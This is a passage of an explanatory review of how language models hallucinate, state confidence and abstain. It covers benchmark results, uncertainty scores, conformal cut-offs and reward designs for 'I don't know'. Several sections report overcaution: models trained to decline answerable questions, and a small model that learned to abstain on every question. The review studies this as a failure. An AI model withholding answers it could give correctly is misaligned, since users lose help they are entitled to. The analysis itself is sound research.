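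Artificial Analysis notes that larger models commonly have more knowledge and are more confident in it. Elon Musk said Grok 4.5 is three times the size of its predecessor, so size may explain much of the change even if the pressure to answer did not increase.

The hallucination rate of Grok models has also moved in both directions. It fell from 64% for Grok 4 to 22% for Grok 4.20, which The Decoder reported as a record low, and a revised version reached 17% in results published by Artificial Analysis. With Grok 4.3, accuracy and the hallucination rate both rose by 8 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

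OpenAI's models show a late improvement. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy recorded so far but hallucinated more than other leading models, and most of its gain over GPT-5.4 came from knowledge (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The later GPT-5.6 Sol had a hallucination rate of 92%, so it hardly ever abstained when it lacked the right answer, despite being instructed to. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this improvement did not reduce accuracy, so the number of wrong answers must have fallen by more than 40%. Unlike Astra, Muse Spark did not manage to avoid errors without giving up right answers.

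Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, by contrast, answered more often when uncertain than Opus 4.8 did, and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. But its overall score, right answers minus wrong ones, improved by 7 points. If Opus 4.8 got between 40% and 60% of the questions right, these figures imply that Opus 5 gave 8 to 10 more right answers per hundred questions and only one to three more wrong ones, a much smaller increase in errors than the 14-point rise suggests.

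The largest change is in Google's models. Gemini 3 Pro gave about 40 wrong answers per hundred questions on the earlier, easier version of Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026) removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On this harder set, Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones per hundred.

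Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the new set, at 68%, but its net score of 46 implies 22 wrong answers per hundred questions, more than four times as many as Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of only 4%, but it was not among the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly. Leading models released within weeks of each other differ greatly in how readily they answer.

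### Radiology's Last Exam

RadLE 2.0, short for "Radiology's Last Exam", tests whether models recognise their limits when they diagnose medical images. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India gave 200 cases to 16 models and compared their results with those of a panel of radiologists. For each case, a model rates its confidence from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know". At high confidence, a right diagnosis earns full points and a wrong one loses the same number, while "I don't know" scores zero.

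The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. There were 200 cases, so each must have been worth at most 10 points. A model that answered everything at full confidence would need about 138 right diagnoses and 62 wrong ones to score 758. Another model could get almost the same score with 76 right diagnoses and 124 abstentions. This difference would matter in a hospital, so readers need the number of errors as well as the total score.

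Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, close to the radiologists', but it did not lead the confidence-weighted ranking. The Decoder reports that several models would have scored much better if they had declined more cases. The problem was worst among models with openly published weights and those trained specifically for medicine, which attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence.

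The scoring may also be flawed. If gains and losses are equal at every confidence level, it isn't a proper scoring rule, because it rewards exaggerated confidence. Someone with a 60% chance of being right expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points at full confidence, but only 1 point for honestly answering "fairly sure" at a level worth 5 points. Part of the gap between two systems could therefore reflect how they use the scale.

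A separate handover index measures whether a system could share the work with a specialist. It combines the reliability of the diagnoses the system makes alone, the share of cases it handles alone, and its success in passing on uncertain cases. Suppose a system diagnoses 120 of 200 cases, gets 90 of them right, and passes on the other 80, of which it would have got 50 wrong. It handles 60% of the cases alone, with 75% reliability. It would have made 80 errors if it had diagnosed every case, and it passed on 50 of those 80 cases. That share is one reasonable way to measure the third part. An index needs all three parts to mark down both a system that passes on every case and one that passes on none.

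Muse Spark 1.1 did best on this index, which is some evidence that its greater caution on factual questions extends to a quite different task. However, The Decoder gives no RadLE result for Muse Spark 1.0, so the newer model's lead may not come from the update.

Newer models are clearly more accurate on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE). When its first version appeared in September 2025, radiologists were right in 83% of cases and the best model in about 30%. By 20 November, Gemini 3.0 Pro had reached 51%, ahead of the 45% achieved by radiology trainees (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*). These results don't include confidence, so they can't show whether the remaining errors became more or less confident.

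### The same question on different days

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun testing chatbots on questions that ordinary people might ask. For its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, researchers asked the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. They assessed the answers for factuality, transparency (which includes communicating uncertainty), timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber.

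Many of the answers were reliable, and none repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive topics. But some chatbots presented old information as current, or gave a rule for one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the weekly support for asylum seekers as £8.86, which had risen to £9.95 in June 2025.

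TRT Haber also describes an error that a reader would have been unlikely to notice. Asked how many migrants had arrived by small boat in the first half of 2026, Gemini subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the 14,526 reported up to 1 August. The result, 12,210, looks like an official statistic, but it includes the arrivals on 1 August.

When asked which major football trophy England last won, several models correctly named the 2025 women's European Championship on some days and the 2022 one on others. As with the invented birthdays, asking only once would have missed the inconsistency. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, thinks the main problem is that the models sound equally confident whether an answer is right, out of date or about something that hasn't happened.

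The report gives a baseline but doesn't show a trend. Full Fact plans further assessments over the next year, which would be more useful for comparing generations if they repeated the same questions. Tests that invite models to abstain, as AA-Omniscience does, may also overstate how often a model admits ignorance in everyday use, because users seldom invite it to. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* describes an Open Data Institute study in which chatbots answering questions about public services rarely admitted that they didn't know.

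### When a model doubts a good argument

Too little confidence can also be a fault. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes forecasts by an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6. Schwarz's company, FutureSearch, had expert forecasters review the agent's 130 worst predictions on the BTF-2 benchmark.

One question, asked in October 2025, was whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's mayoral election. The agent found that 1.1 million had voted in the primary and that turnout in the general election had historically been 1.22 times as high, which gives 1.34 million. It then dismissed the ratio as unstable and put the probability at 25%, but more than 2 million people voted.

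In two other cases, the agent described how an event could happen and then gave it a low probability. It gave an 8% chance that the UN Security Council would adopt a ceasefire resolution without an American veto, and a 10% chance of confirmed direct contact between the American and Venezuelan governments. Both events happened, the first in the way the agent had described.

"Underconfident" is a slightly misleading word for these forecasts. An 8% chance that something will happen is a 92% chance that it won't, so the agent was highly confident in the wrong outcome. Its Brier score on the ceasefire question was 0.92², or about 0.85, whereas an uninformed forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The agent gave too little weight to its own argument and too much to the assumption that nothing unusual would happen. A fourth example doesn't fit this description, because the agent gave an 85% chance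 that the Argentine peso would lose at least 8% of its value, and it lost about 5%.

Schwarz suggests that training against overconfidence might make models unwilling to state well-founded conclusions. That is plausible, but the examples can't establish it. Even a well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes give low probabilities to events that happen, and reviewers who start from the worst predictions will find those cases. The New York case is more informative than the others because the agent's stated reasoning favoured one answer and its forecast favoured the other. Measuring how often this happens would require a sample of forecasts chosen without regard to the outcome.

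### How far the comparisons reach

The 2024 pattern no longer holds generally on factual questions when models are invited to abstain. The number of wrong answers has fallen in several recent updates, sharply in some, and risen in others, most clearly from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5. Updates that hardly changed accuracy are the best evidence about willingness to answer, because greater knowledge can't explain the result. Muse Spark became considerably more cautious from version 1.0 to 1.1, while its accuracy fell by only 4 points.

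Even that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of optimisation pressure. Muse Spark 1.1 also performed much better at coding and office tasks and could process about four times as much text at once, so Meta had changed far more than the model's readiness to answer. No comparable series of results tracks successive models on longer reports, software or everyday conversation, so it is unknown whether confident errors are becoming more or less common there.

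## Setting a threshold below which the system does not answer

The tests in the previous section left abstaining up to each model, and models differed widely in how often they did it. A developer can also impose a rule, known as selective prediction, by scoring how uncertain each answer is and withholding those above a cut-off. This works with a model that has already been trained, and a developer who has some questions with known answers can choose the cut-off so that a statistical guarantee applies. However, the guarantee is weaker than it seems, and most uncertainty scores miss errors that a model makes consistently.

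### Error against coverage

Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, and each answer has a confidence score between 0 and 1. The table shows what happens as the developer raises the cut-off.

| Cut-off | Answered | Wrong | Wrong, out of answers given | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 25% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 60 | 12 | 20% | 12% |
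| 0.9 | 40 | 5 | 12.5% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 10 | 2 | 20% | 2% |

A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among the answers given against coverage. With an ideal score, the system would withhold all 30 wrong answers before any right one, so the error rate would be zero at any coverage up to 70%. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) measures the area between the actual curve and this ideal one. It also reports the AUROC, which averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers and can therefore hide errors among the most confident ones. In the table, 2 of the 10 most confident answers are wrong, so the strictest cut-off gives a higher error rate than the next-strictest.

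If the developer knows how much worse an error is than not answering, and the confidence score is a calibrated probability, Chow's rule gives the cut-off. Otherwise, the developer can try different cut-offs on questions with known answers, which only requires that correct answers tend to score higher than wrong ones.

### Where the score comes from

The score that takes the least compute is the average log probability of the answer's tokens. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models that handle images as well as text, found that the entropy at the most uncertain token was a better guide than the average over all tokens. This makes sense for short facts, because a wrong date may be wrong in only one token while the rest of the sentence is predictable.

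Another source is agreement among repeated answers. The two-attempt check on SimpleQA was a minimal version of this. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemini Pro answer each question once with randomness switched off and ten more times with it on. They then asked the model how many of the ten matched the first in meaning. Having a model compare meanings is important for long answers, which almost never match word for word.

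*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses entropy to measure how far a model's answers agree. The method samples ten answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A language model checks the implications. Semantic entropy is −Σ p ln p, the formula used earlier for tokens, except that p is now the probability of each group. In the simplest version, which worked about as well as the full one, p is the group's share of the ten answers.

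One of their questions was what the drug sotorasib targets. A model sometimes gave the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. If seven of ten answers name G12C and three name G12D, semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or 0.61. It would be 0 if all ten agreed, 1.03 if five gave one answer, three another and two a third, and 2.30 if no two agreed. If all ten were worded differently, entropy calculated over wordings would be 2.30 in all these cases, even when every answer named G12C.

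Semantic entropy depends on how the answers are grouped by meaning. When some of a model's answers dated the launch of a British television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998, the method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer. Semantic entropy also describes the whole set of answers rather than the one the user sees. If nine answers agree and one differs, the entropy is only 0.33, even if the user sees the one that differs. Counting how many of the other answers match the one shown would flag it.

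Longer texts take more work, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues split 21 biographies that GPT-4 wrote into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. Semantic entropy identified false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

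A model's stated confidence can be obtained by asking the model for it. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes several ways to word the request. The model can reason first and then give a figure, or list several candidate answers with a probability for each. In a stricter version, the probabilities must add up to 100%, including a share for "none of the above", which makes it harder to call every candidate likely. According to Wang and Zhang, the main weakness is that the figure may reflect a communication style the model learned in training. A related method, P(True), shows the model several of its own answers, asks whether one of them is true, and uses the probability the model assigns to "true" as the confidence figure.

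Finally, a developer with access to a model's internal activity can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from this activity whether the answer will be right. The probe used by Phillips and colleagues uses only the activity produced by the question, so it can estimate the risk of error before the model starts to answer. It has to be trained on questions where someone has already marked the model's answers right or wrong.

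| Score | Extra computation per question | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | Access to the probabilities |
| Stated confidence | A few words, or one more request | Only the text |
| Agreement or semantic entropy | Typically ten more answers, plus comparisons | Only the text |
| Probe | Almost none | Internal activity and marked answers |

### How well the scores find errors

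Semantic entropy clearly outperformed the other methods on older models such as LLaMA 2. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.687 for a probe. The probe did even worse when trained on one set of questions and tested on another.

More recent evaluations have not found one method that is consistently best. Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that need only a model's text, using four models and four dataset settings, and none was best in every case. Methods that compare several candidate answers generally did well, as did combinations of different signals. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) includes one such combination, which merges the model's own probabilities with the agreement among its answers.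 The methods that require the most computation have several copies of a model discuss or cross-examine an answer.

In the comparison of models that handle images, a refinement of semantic entropy that allows for degrees of similarity had the best AUROC on 11 of 12 models. P(True) came second and matched it on the largest models. Stated confidence was among the weakest scores. Of the replies with a usable figure, 80.7% gave the maximum confidence whether or not the answer was right, and larger models were no better. With four-fifths of the answers tied at the maximum, hardly any threshold would be useful. The reasoning models tested by Yoon and colleagues spread their confidence levels more widely, so not every kind of model has this weakness. Inviting the model to abstain failed on small, older models, but on Qwen2-VL-72B and Qwen3-VL-8B it beat every other method on one of the measures.

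Even a single method's performance on the same model can vary greatly between benchmarks. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports that semantic entropy on Llama-3.2-1B had an AUROC of 0.77 on one benchmark and 0.54, barely better than chance, on another. Phillips and colleagues found smaller but still considerable differences between models on TriviaQA.

| Model | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, probe |
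|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

The Qwen results show the main weakness of using agreement as a score. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, perhaps because it learned a common misconception, semantic entropy is 0 and the threshold does not catch the error. Farquhar and colleagues state this limit and claim to detect only arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next. Qwen's answers had an entropy near 0 on a large share of the questions, including many it got wrong. The probe gave these questions a range of scores and often rated the wrong answers as riskier.

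Consistent errors limit how far a cut-off can lower the error rate. Suppose 40 of 100 answers have an entropy of 0, and 6 of those 40 are wrong. No cut-off can separate answers with identical scores, so the system either gives all 40, with an error rate of 15%, or gives none. Phillips and colleagues found such a limit when they tested Ministral 8B on biomedical questions. They set the cut-off to meet a strict target on one set of questions, but the error rate on new questions was well above the target. Combining entropy with the probe brought the rate much closer to it.

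The combination helped in most of Phillips and colleagues' tests, but it didn't reliably help semantic entropy meet its targets on the hardest set, open-ended medical questions. They say it adds no computation beyond a single run of the model, but this is true only when the probe is combined with token probabilities, because semantic entropy still needs ten answers. All four models were small and all the answers short, so larger models or longer texts may behave differently. Training with right-or-wrong rewards may make the problem worse, because it makes a model's outputs more alike, but they didn't compare models before and after such training.

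### A cut-off with a guarantee

A cut-off that gave a 5% error rate on past questions may do worse on new ones, partly because the developer picked it for doing well on the old ones. Conformal risk control is a statistical method that corrects for this. It uses a calibration set of examples with known answers and makes no assumptions about how the model works. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use it to decide when a chatbot should abstain.

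Let W be the number of wrong answers that the system would give on n calibration questions at a particular cut-off. For a target error rate α, the developer picks the lowest cut-off for which

(W + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

With 199 calibration questions and a target of 5%, W + 1 can be at most 10, so the cut-off can let through at most 9 wrong answers. The added 1 assumes that the system will get the next question wrong. With fewer than 19 calibration questions, the system can't meet the 5% target even if it answers all of them correctly, so it has to abstain on every question.

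The proof starts with a developer who also knows the outcome of the next question and chooses the lowest cut-off that lets through at most 10 wrong answers among all 200 questions. If the next question is equally likely to be any of the 200, the chance that it is one of those errors is at most 5%. The real rule, which allows at most 9 errors among the 199 known questions, is at least as strict, because one more question can add at most one error. A stricter cut-off never adds errors, so the chance under the real rule is also at most 5%.

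*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the 5% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new questions. A developer has only one calibration set, which may contain unusually few confident errors. If no two answers have the same score and the model makes plenty of errors when it answers everything, slightly under half of possible sets of 199 questions lead to a true error rate above 5%, and about one in ten leads to a rate above 7%. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore also test stricter rules that hold for most calibration sets. To keep the true rate at or below 5% for at least nine sets in ten, the developer could let through only 5 wrong answers instead of 9.

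In experiments with Gemini Pro, the method reliably kept the error rate within its limit. On questions with longer answers, the system had to abstain much less often when the score came from agreement than when it came from token probabilities. On short trivia questions, the two scores did about equally well.

The guarantee also depends on the grader that decides which answers are wrong. When Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 of the longer answers by hand, a standard measure based on shared words had misjudged 45 of them. They then had the language model rate how similar each answer was to the correct one instead, which reduced the mistakes to 4. By their calculation, the measured error rate could still be up to 5 percentage points below the true one, on average.

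### Errors among the answers a user sees

The target limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. In the table at the start of this section, a system with a cut-off of 0.9 answers 40 of every 100 questions and gets 5 wrong. This meets the target, but 12.5% of the answers users see are wrong. A system that answered 5% of questions would meet the target even if every answer was wrong.

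Errors are counted this way for a mathematical reason, which is that the share of errors among all questions cannot rise as the cut-off rises. The share among answers given can rise, as it does from 12.5% to 20% in the table. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that if the error measure can rise with the cut-off, the method can miss its target by an arbitrary amount.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes one repair, which assigns each question the highest loss it would incur at the chosen cut-off or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but can make it useless. A developer aiming for 5% errors among the answers given could set the loss at 0.95 for a wrong answer, −0.05 for a right one and 0 for an abstention, and require the average loss to be at most 0. Because a stricter cut-off could turn any right answer into an abstention, the repair replaces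 every −0.05 with 0. Right answers then no longer offset wrong ones, and the system has to abstain on everything.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee depends on stability, which roughly means that removing one example from the data hardly changes the result. Losses that only fall are one case, and the method can extend to other losses that are stable enough. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues mention the simpler option of testing a fixed list of cut-offs and demanding stronger evidence for each one, because trying many cut-offs makes a lucky result more likely.

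### When the questions change

The guarantee depends on new questions coming from the same mix as the calibration questions. Suppose 90% of the calibration questions are easy and 10% are hard, and the system gives wrong answers to 3% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. Its overall error rate is 5%. If half of next month's questions are hard, the rate rises to 13%, although neither the model nor the cut-off has changed.

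Neural networks are often highly confident on unfamiliar inputs. If their confidence fell on unfamiliar questions, the system would abstain more often and the damage would be smaller. Cheon and Paik (2024), in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, trace the problem to before training starts. They found that a new network, which normally starts with random internal settings, can already be highly confident in some categories despite having learned nothing. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, on 9 April 2026, as "Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration", according to *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”*, an announcement by KAIST, the Korean university where the work was done.

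Their remedy is to train the network briefly on images of pure noise, each with a random label. Nothing in the noise predicts the label, so with ten categories the network does best by giving each a probability of about 10%. The network then starts training on real images with its confidence close to chance.

Cheon and Paik tested this on networks of two to six layers, which they trained on between 500 and 32,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles. In ten networks first trained on noise, the gap between average confidence and accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from zero, while networks without this warm-up remained overconfident. The improvement persisted when the researchers compared networks at equal accuracy, and it was largest for deep networks with little data. The warm-up also lowered confidence on pictures of house numbers, which the training data did not include.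 A confidence cut-off could therefore separate familiar from unfamiliar images more reliably.

KAIST's announcement links this initial overconfidence to hallucination in generative AI, but the preprint's experiments did not test that link. Cheon and Paik acknowledge that their networks and tasks were much simpler than language models, though they expect the results to carry over. The GPT-4 evidence described earlier gives some reason for doubt, because that model was well calibrated after pretraining and became less so during post-training, long after its random initialization.

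*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) also traces the problem to later in training. It reports that models are better calibrated early in training or fine-tuning and gradually lose their uncertainty as training continues. The proposed remedy, tested on eight models including Llama and Qwen, keeps the later model's predictions close to the early model's. Both accounts could be right, since a network might start out overconfident, become better calibrated and then grow overconfident again.

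### Uneven effects across groups

A low average error rate can hide large differences between groups of people. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues examined five datasets on which earlier research had found models relying on misleading shortcuts. One dataset is used to train models to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then tends to miss patients who have the fluid but no tube, and these may be the patients nobody has diagnosed yet.

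On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the models abstained more, but the group with the lowest accuracy improved less than the others or got worse. In MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, answering only the most confident half of the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. In CelebA, where models identify hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the models abstained more. Results for the worst group of X-ray patients were mixed.

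Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which equals the model's confidence if its answer is right and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. Abstention removes the cases with margins closest to zero. Suppose the margins in a large group are normally distributed with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while those in a small group have the same spread but an average of −0.5. Without abstention, the model is right 84% of the time in the large group and 31% in the small one. If it answers only when its confidence is at least 1, accuracy rises to 96% in the large group and falls to 18% in the small one.

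Jones and colleagues tested whether abstention merely preserved existing gaps in accuracy between groups by comparing each model with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but abstained without regard to group. The real models were substantially less accurate on the worst-performing group, so the choice of which cases to leave unanswered had widened the gap. They tested classifiers on datasets chosen for their known shortcuts, so the results don't show how often this happens with chatbots.

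When Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate across groups before adding a cut-off, abstaining more improved accuracy in every group. This requires training data labelled by group, which developers often don't have. A developer who can identify each case's group when the system is in use could also apply the conformal rule to each group separately, with at least 19 calibration examples per group for a 5% target. Each group would then have its own guarantee, but the system might decline nearly every case from the group it serves worst.

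## Training a model to abstain or to state its confidence

Applying a cut-off doesn't change the model, so it works only as well as the uncertainty score it uses. Developers can also train a model to abstain or to state its confidence. One design gives "I don't know" its own reward. Another has the model always answer and state how likely the answer is to be right, so that a developer or user can apply a threshold later. Both can reduce confident errors. However, rewarding abstention tends to reduce the number of right answers too, and under some conditions it can lead a model to abstain on every question. Rewarding accurate confidence avoids that problem in theory and in early tests, but models tend to state the same few numbers whatever the question.

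### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

TruthRL (Wei and colleagues, 2025) trains a model with GRPO, giving 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The error penalty (λ) is 1, so the answering threshold is 50%. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is otherwise critical of such rewards, but acknowledges that TruthRL reduced hallucinations without runaway refusal.

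Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, kept the rewards of 1 and −1 but varied the reward for abstaining, r. Answering is then better when p − (1 − p) exceeds r, that is, when

p > (1 + r) ÷ 2

The study used GRPO to train two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on about 8,000 questions. The main experiment used medical entrance exam questions with four options plus "I don't know", and the prompt told the models to answer only if certain. The table gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on about 100 test questions.

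| Reward for abstaining | Answering threshold | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

At a reward of 0.3, Qwen gave 17 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than before training, but also 17 fewer right ones, so about half of the answers it learned to withhold would have been right. That trade is sensible under a rule that makes answering worthwhile only when the answer is more than 65% likely to be right, but it doesn't help a user who minds a wrong answer no more than they value a right one.

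Granite reacted much more abruptly. Its abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78% when the reward for abstaining rose from −0.25 to 0, and at 0.3 it stopped answering altogether. With a reward of 0.3, abstaining every time earns 0.30 points per question, while the version trained with a reward of 0 would have earned about 0.32 (0.15 − 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.78). Abstaining every time was therefore probably not the best Granite could do, although a difference this small could be chance with so few test questions.

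On open-ended mathematics questions, Granite had the opposite problem. Before training, it said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of cases, so GRPO had almost no abstentions to reinforce, and Granite still never abstained after training with a reward of −0.25. Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned it on examples with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". After further training with a reward of −0.5, it got 35% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%.

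They count this as a success because the untrained model got 54% wrong. But the version that never abstained got 66% right and 34% wrong. Compared with that version, the model taught to abstain gave 31 fewer right answers and 8 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, and a smaller share of its answers were right (57% instead of 66%).

### Rewards for spotting what is missing

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a model to recognise unanswerable questions and explain why it can't answer them. They started with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and fine-tuned it on 4,600 example responses. They then applied GRPO to a mixture of problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. If a problem has no answer, "I don't know" earns 0.3 points, plus another 0.7 if a small verifier model judges that the response correctly identifies what is missing. On answerable problems, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one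 0, and "I don't know" −1. (Every response can also earn a point for following the required format.)

This reward therefore penalizes abstaining on an answerable problem more than getting it wrong. Suppose a model has no chance of solving a problem, and its explanations for abstaining on unanswerable problems are right 80% of the time. Abstaining then earns an average of 0.86 points if the problem is unanswerable and −1 if it isn't, while guessing earns 0 either way, so the model should guess unless it thinks the problem is at least 54% likely to be unanswerable. Like the mixture of problems that Shi and colleagues used, this reward teaches a model to notice missing information but doesn't teach it to withhold an answer that is probably wrong.

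The table shows results on a test that Liang and colleagues built mainly from AbstentionBench.

| Version of the 3B model | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Five examples in the prompt, no training | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Full training | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
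| Full training, no penalty for declining answerable questions | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |

Before training, the model declined answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones, so its abstentions were a misleading sign of which questions were unanswerable. Full training reversed this pattern and raised the share of unanswerable questions on which the model both abstained and correctly explained the problem from 0.6% to 55.1%. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, scored 46.5% on the same measure.

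Liang and colleagues conclude that the model's performance on answerable questions did not suffer, because accuracy rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. A fairer comparison is with a model trained only on answerable questions, and the fully trained model was about 10 percentage points less accurate than that one. Its rate of wrong answers to answerable questions was also about 10 points lower, so roughly half of its unnecessary abstentions replaced wrong answers.

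Prompting achieved much of the same effect. With five worked examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, the untrained model declined 59.2% of the unanswerable questions. The gains from training were also smaller on two benchmarks the model had not been trained on, where abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1% and from 82.3% to 91.4%.

The results depend heavily on the penalty for declining answerable questions. When trained without this penalty, the model declined 82.4% of the unanswerable questions but got only 46.1% of the answerable ones right, almost a third fewer than the version trained without unanswerable questions.

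### How a penalty for errors can end in silence

Che and colleagues argue that the way training adjusts a model can lead it to abstain on every question, as Granite did, even if the scoring rule is sound. Granite's result could also be a quirk of one small model.

Suppose a model gets half of its training questions right 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. With a wrong-answer penalty of λ = 4.5, answering is worthwhile only when the model has more than an 82% chance of being right. Answering an easy question earns 0.9 − 4.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 points on average, and answering a hard one earns 0.2 − 4.5 × 0.8 = −3.4. The best strategy is to answer only the easy questions, which averages about 0.23 points over all questions, while answering everything averages −1.48. A model that starts by answering nearly everything can quickly gain a lot by becoming less willing to answer in general.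 Learning to tell easy questions from hard ones takes longer, and the model may have almost stopped answering by the time it could do so.

A model that has gone too far should be able to recover, since answering easy questions still pays. The difficulty is that the training signal has faded by then. Let a be the probability that the model answers, and let v be the internal score that determines it, so that a = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−v)). A small change in v changes a by a × (1 − a) times as much. The push that the reward gives to v is therefore

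a × (1 − a) × [p − λ(1 − p)]

The factor a × (1 − a) is 0.25 if the model answers half the time, about 0.01 if it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 if it answers 0.01% of the time. When the model rarely answers, training rarely samples an answer that could be rewarded.

Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. One might expect this penalty to pull the model back. But for the choice between answering and abstaining, the pull is

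β × a × (1 − a) × (v − v₀)

where β is the strength of the penalty and v₀ is the starting score. The same factor appears again, so the pull back towards answering fades together with the reward's push.

The KL penalty is also bounded. A model that starts by answering 88% of questions and ends by refusing everything diverges by −ln 0.12, or about 2.1. At typical strengths of 0.001 to 0.05, the penalty is at most 0.11 points per question, while refusing everything saves 1.3 points in the example. Standard training doesn't measure the divergence in the opposite direction, but Che and colleagues note that doing so would help, because the penalty would then grow without limit as answers disappeared.

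As the model stops answering questions, its average reward seems to improve steadily, so someone watching it would see no warning. The reward rises from well below zero towards zero, and the remaining loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time.

Che and colleagues prove this result under three conditions. First, answering every question must lose points on average, which happens if the model's average accuracy is below the answering threshold. Second, decisions on different questions must depend on a shared signal with a limited range, so that training on hard questions also affects easy ones. Third, the model must itself choose whether to abstain during training. If any of these conditions is missing, the collapse doesn't occur in the class of models they analyse. For instance, if every question had a separate score, each score would settle on the right side of the threshold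 or close to it. The collapse isn't strictly permanent, but escaping it can take an extremely long time.

### When every penalty becomes a penalty of 1

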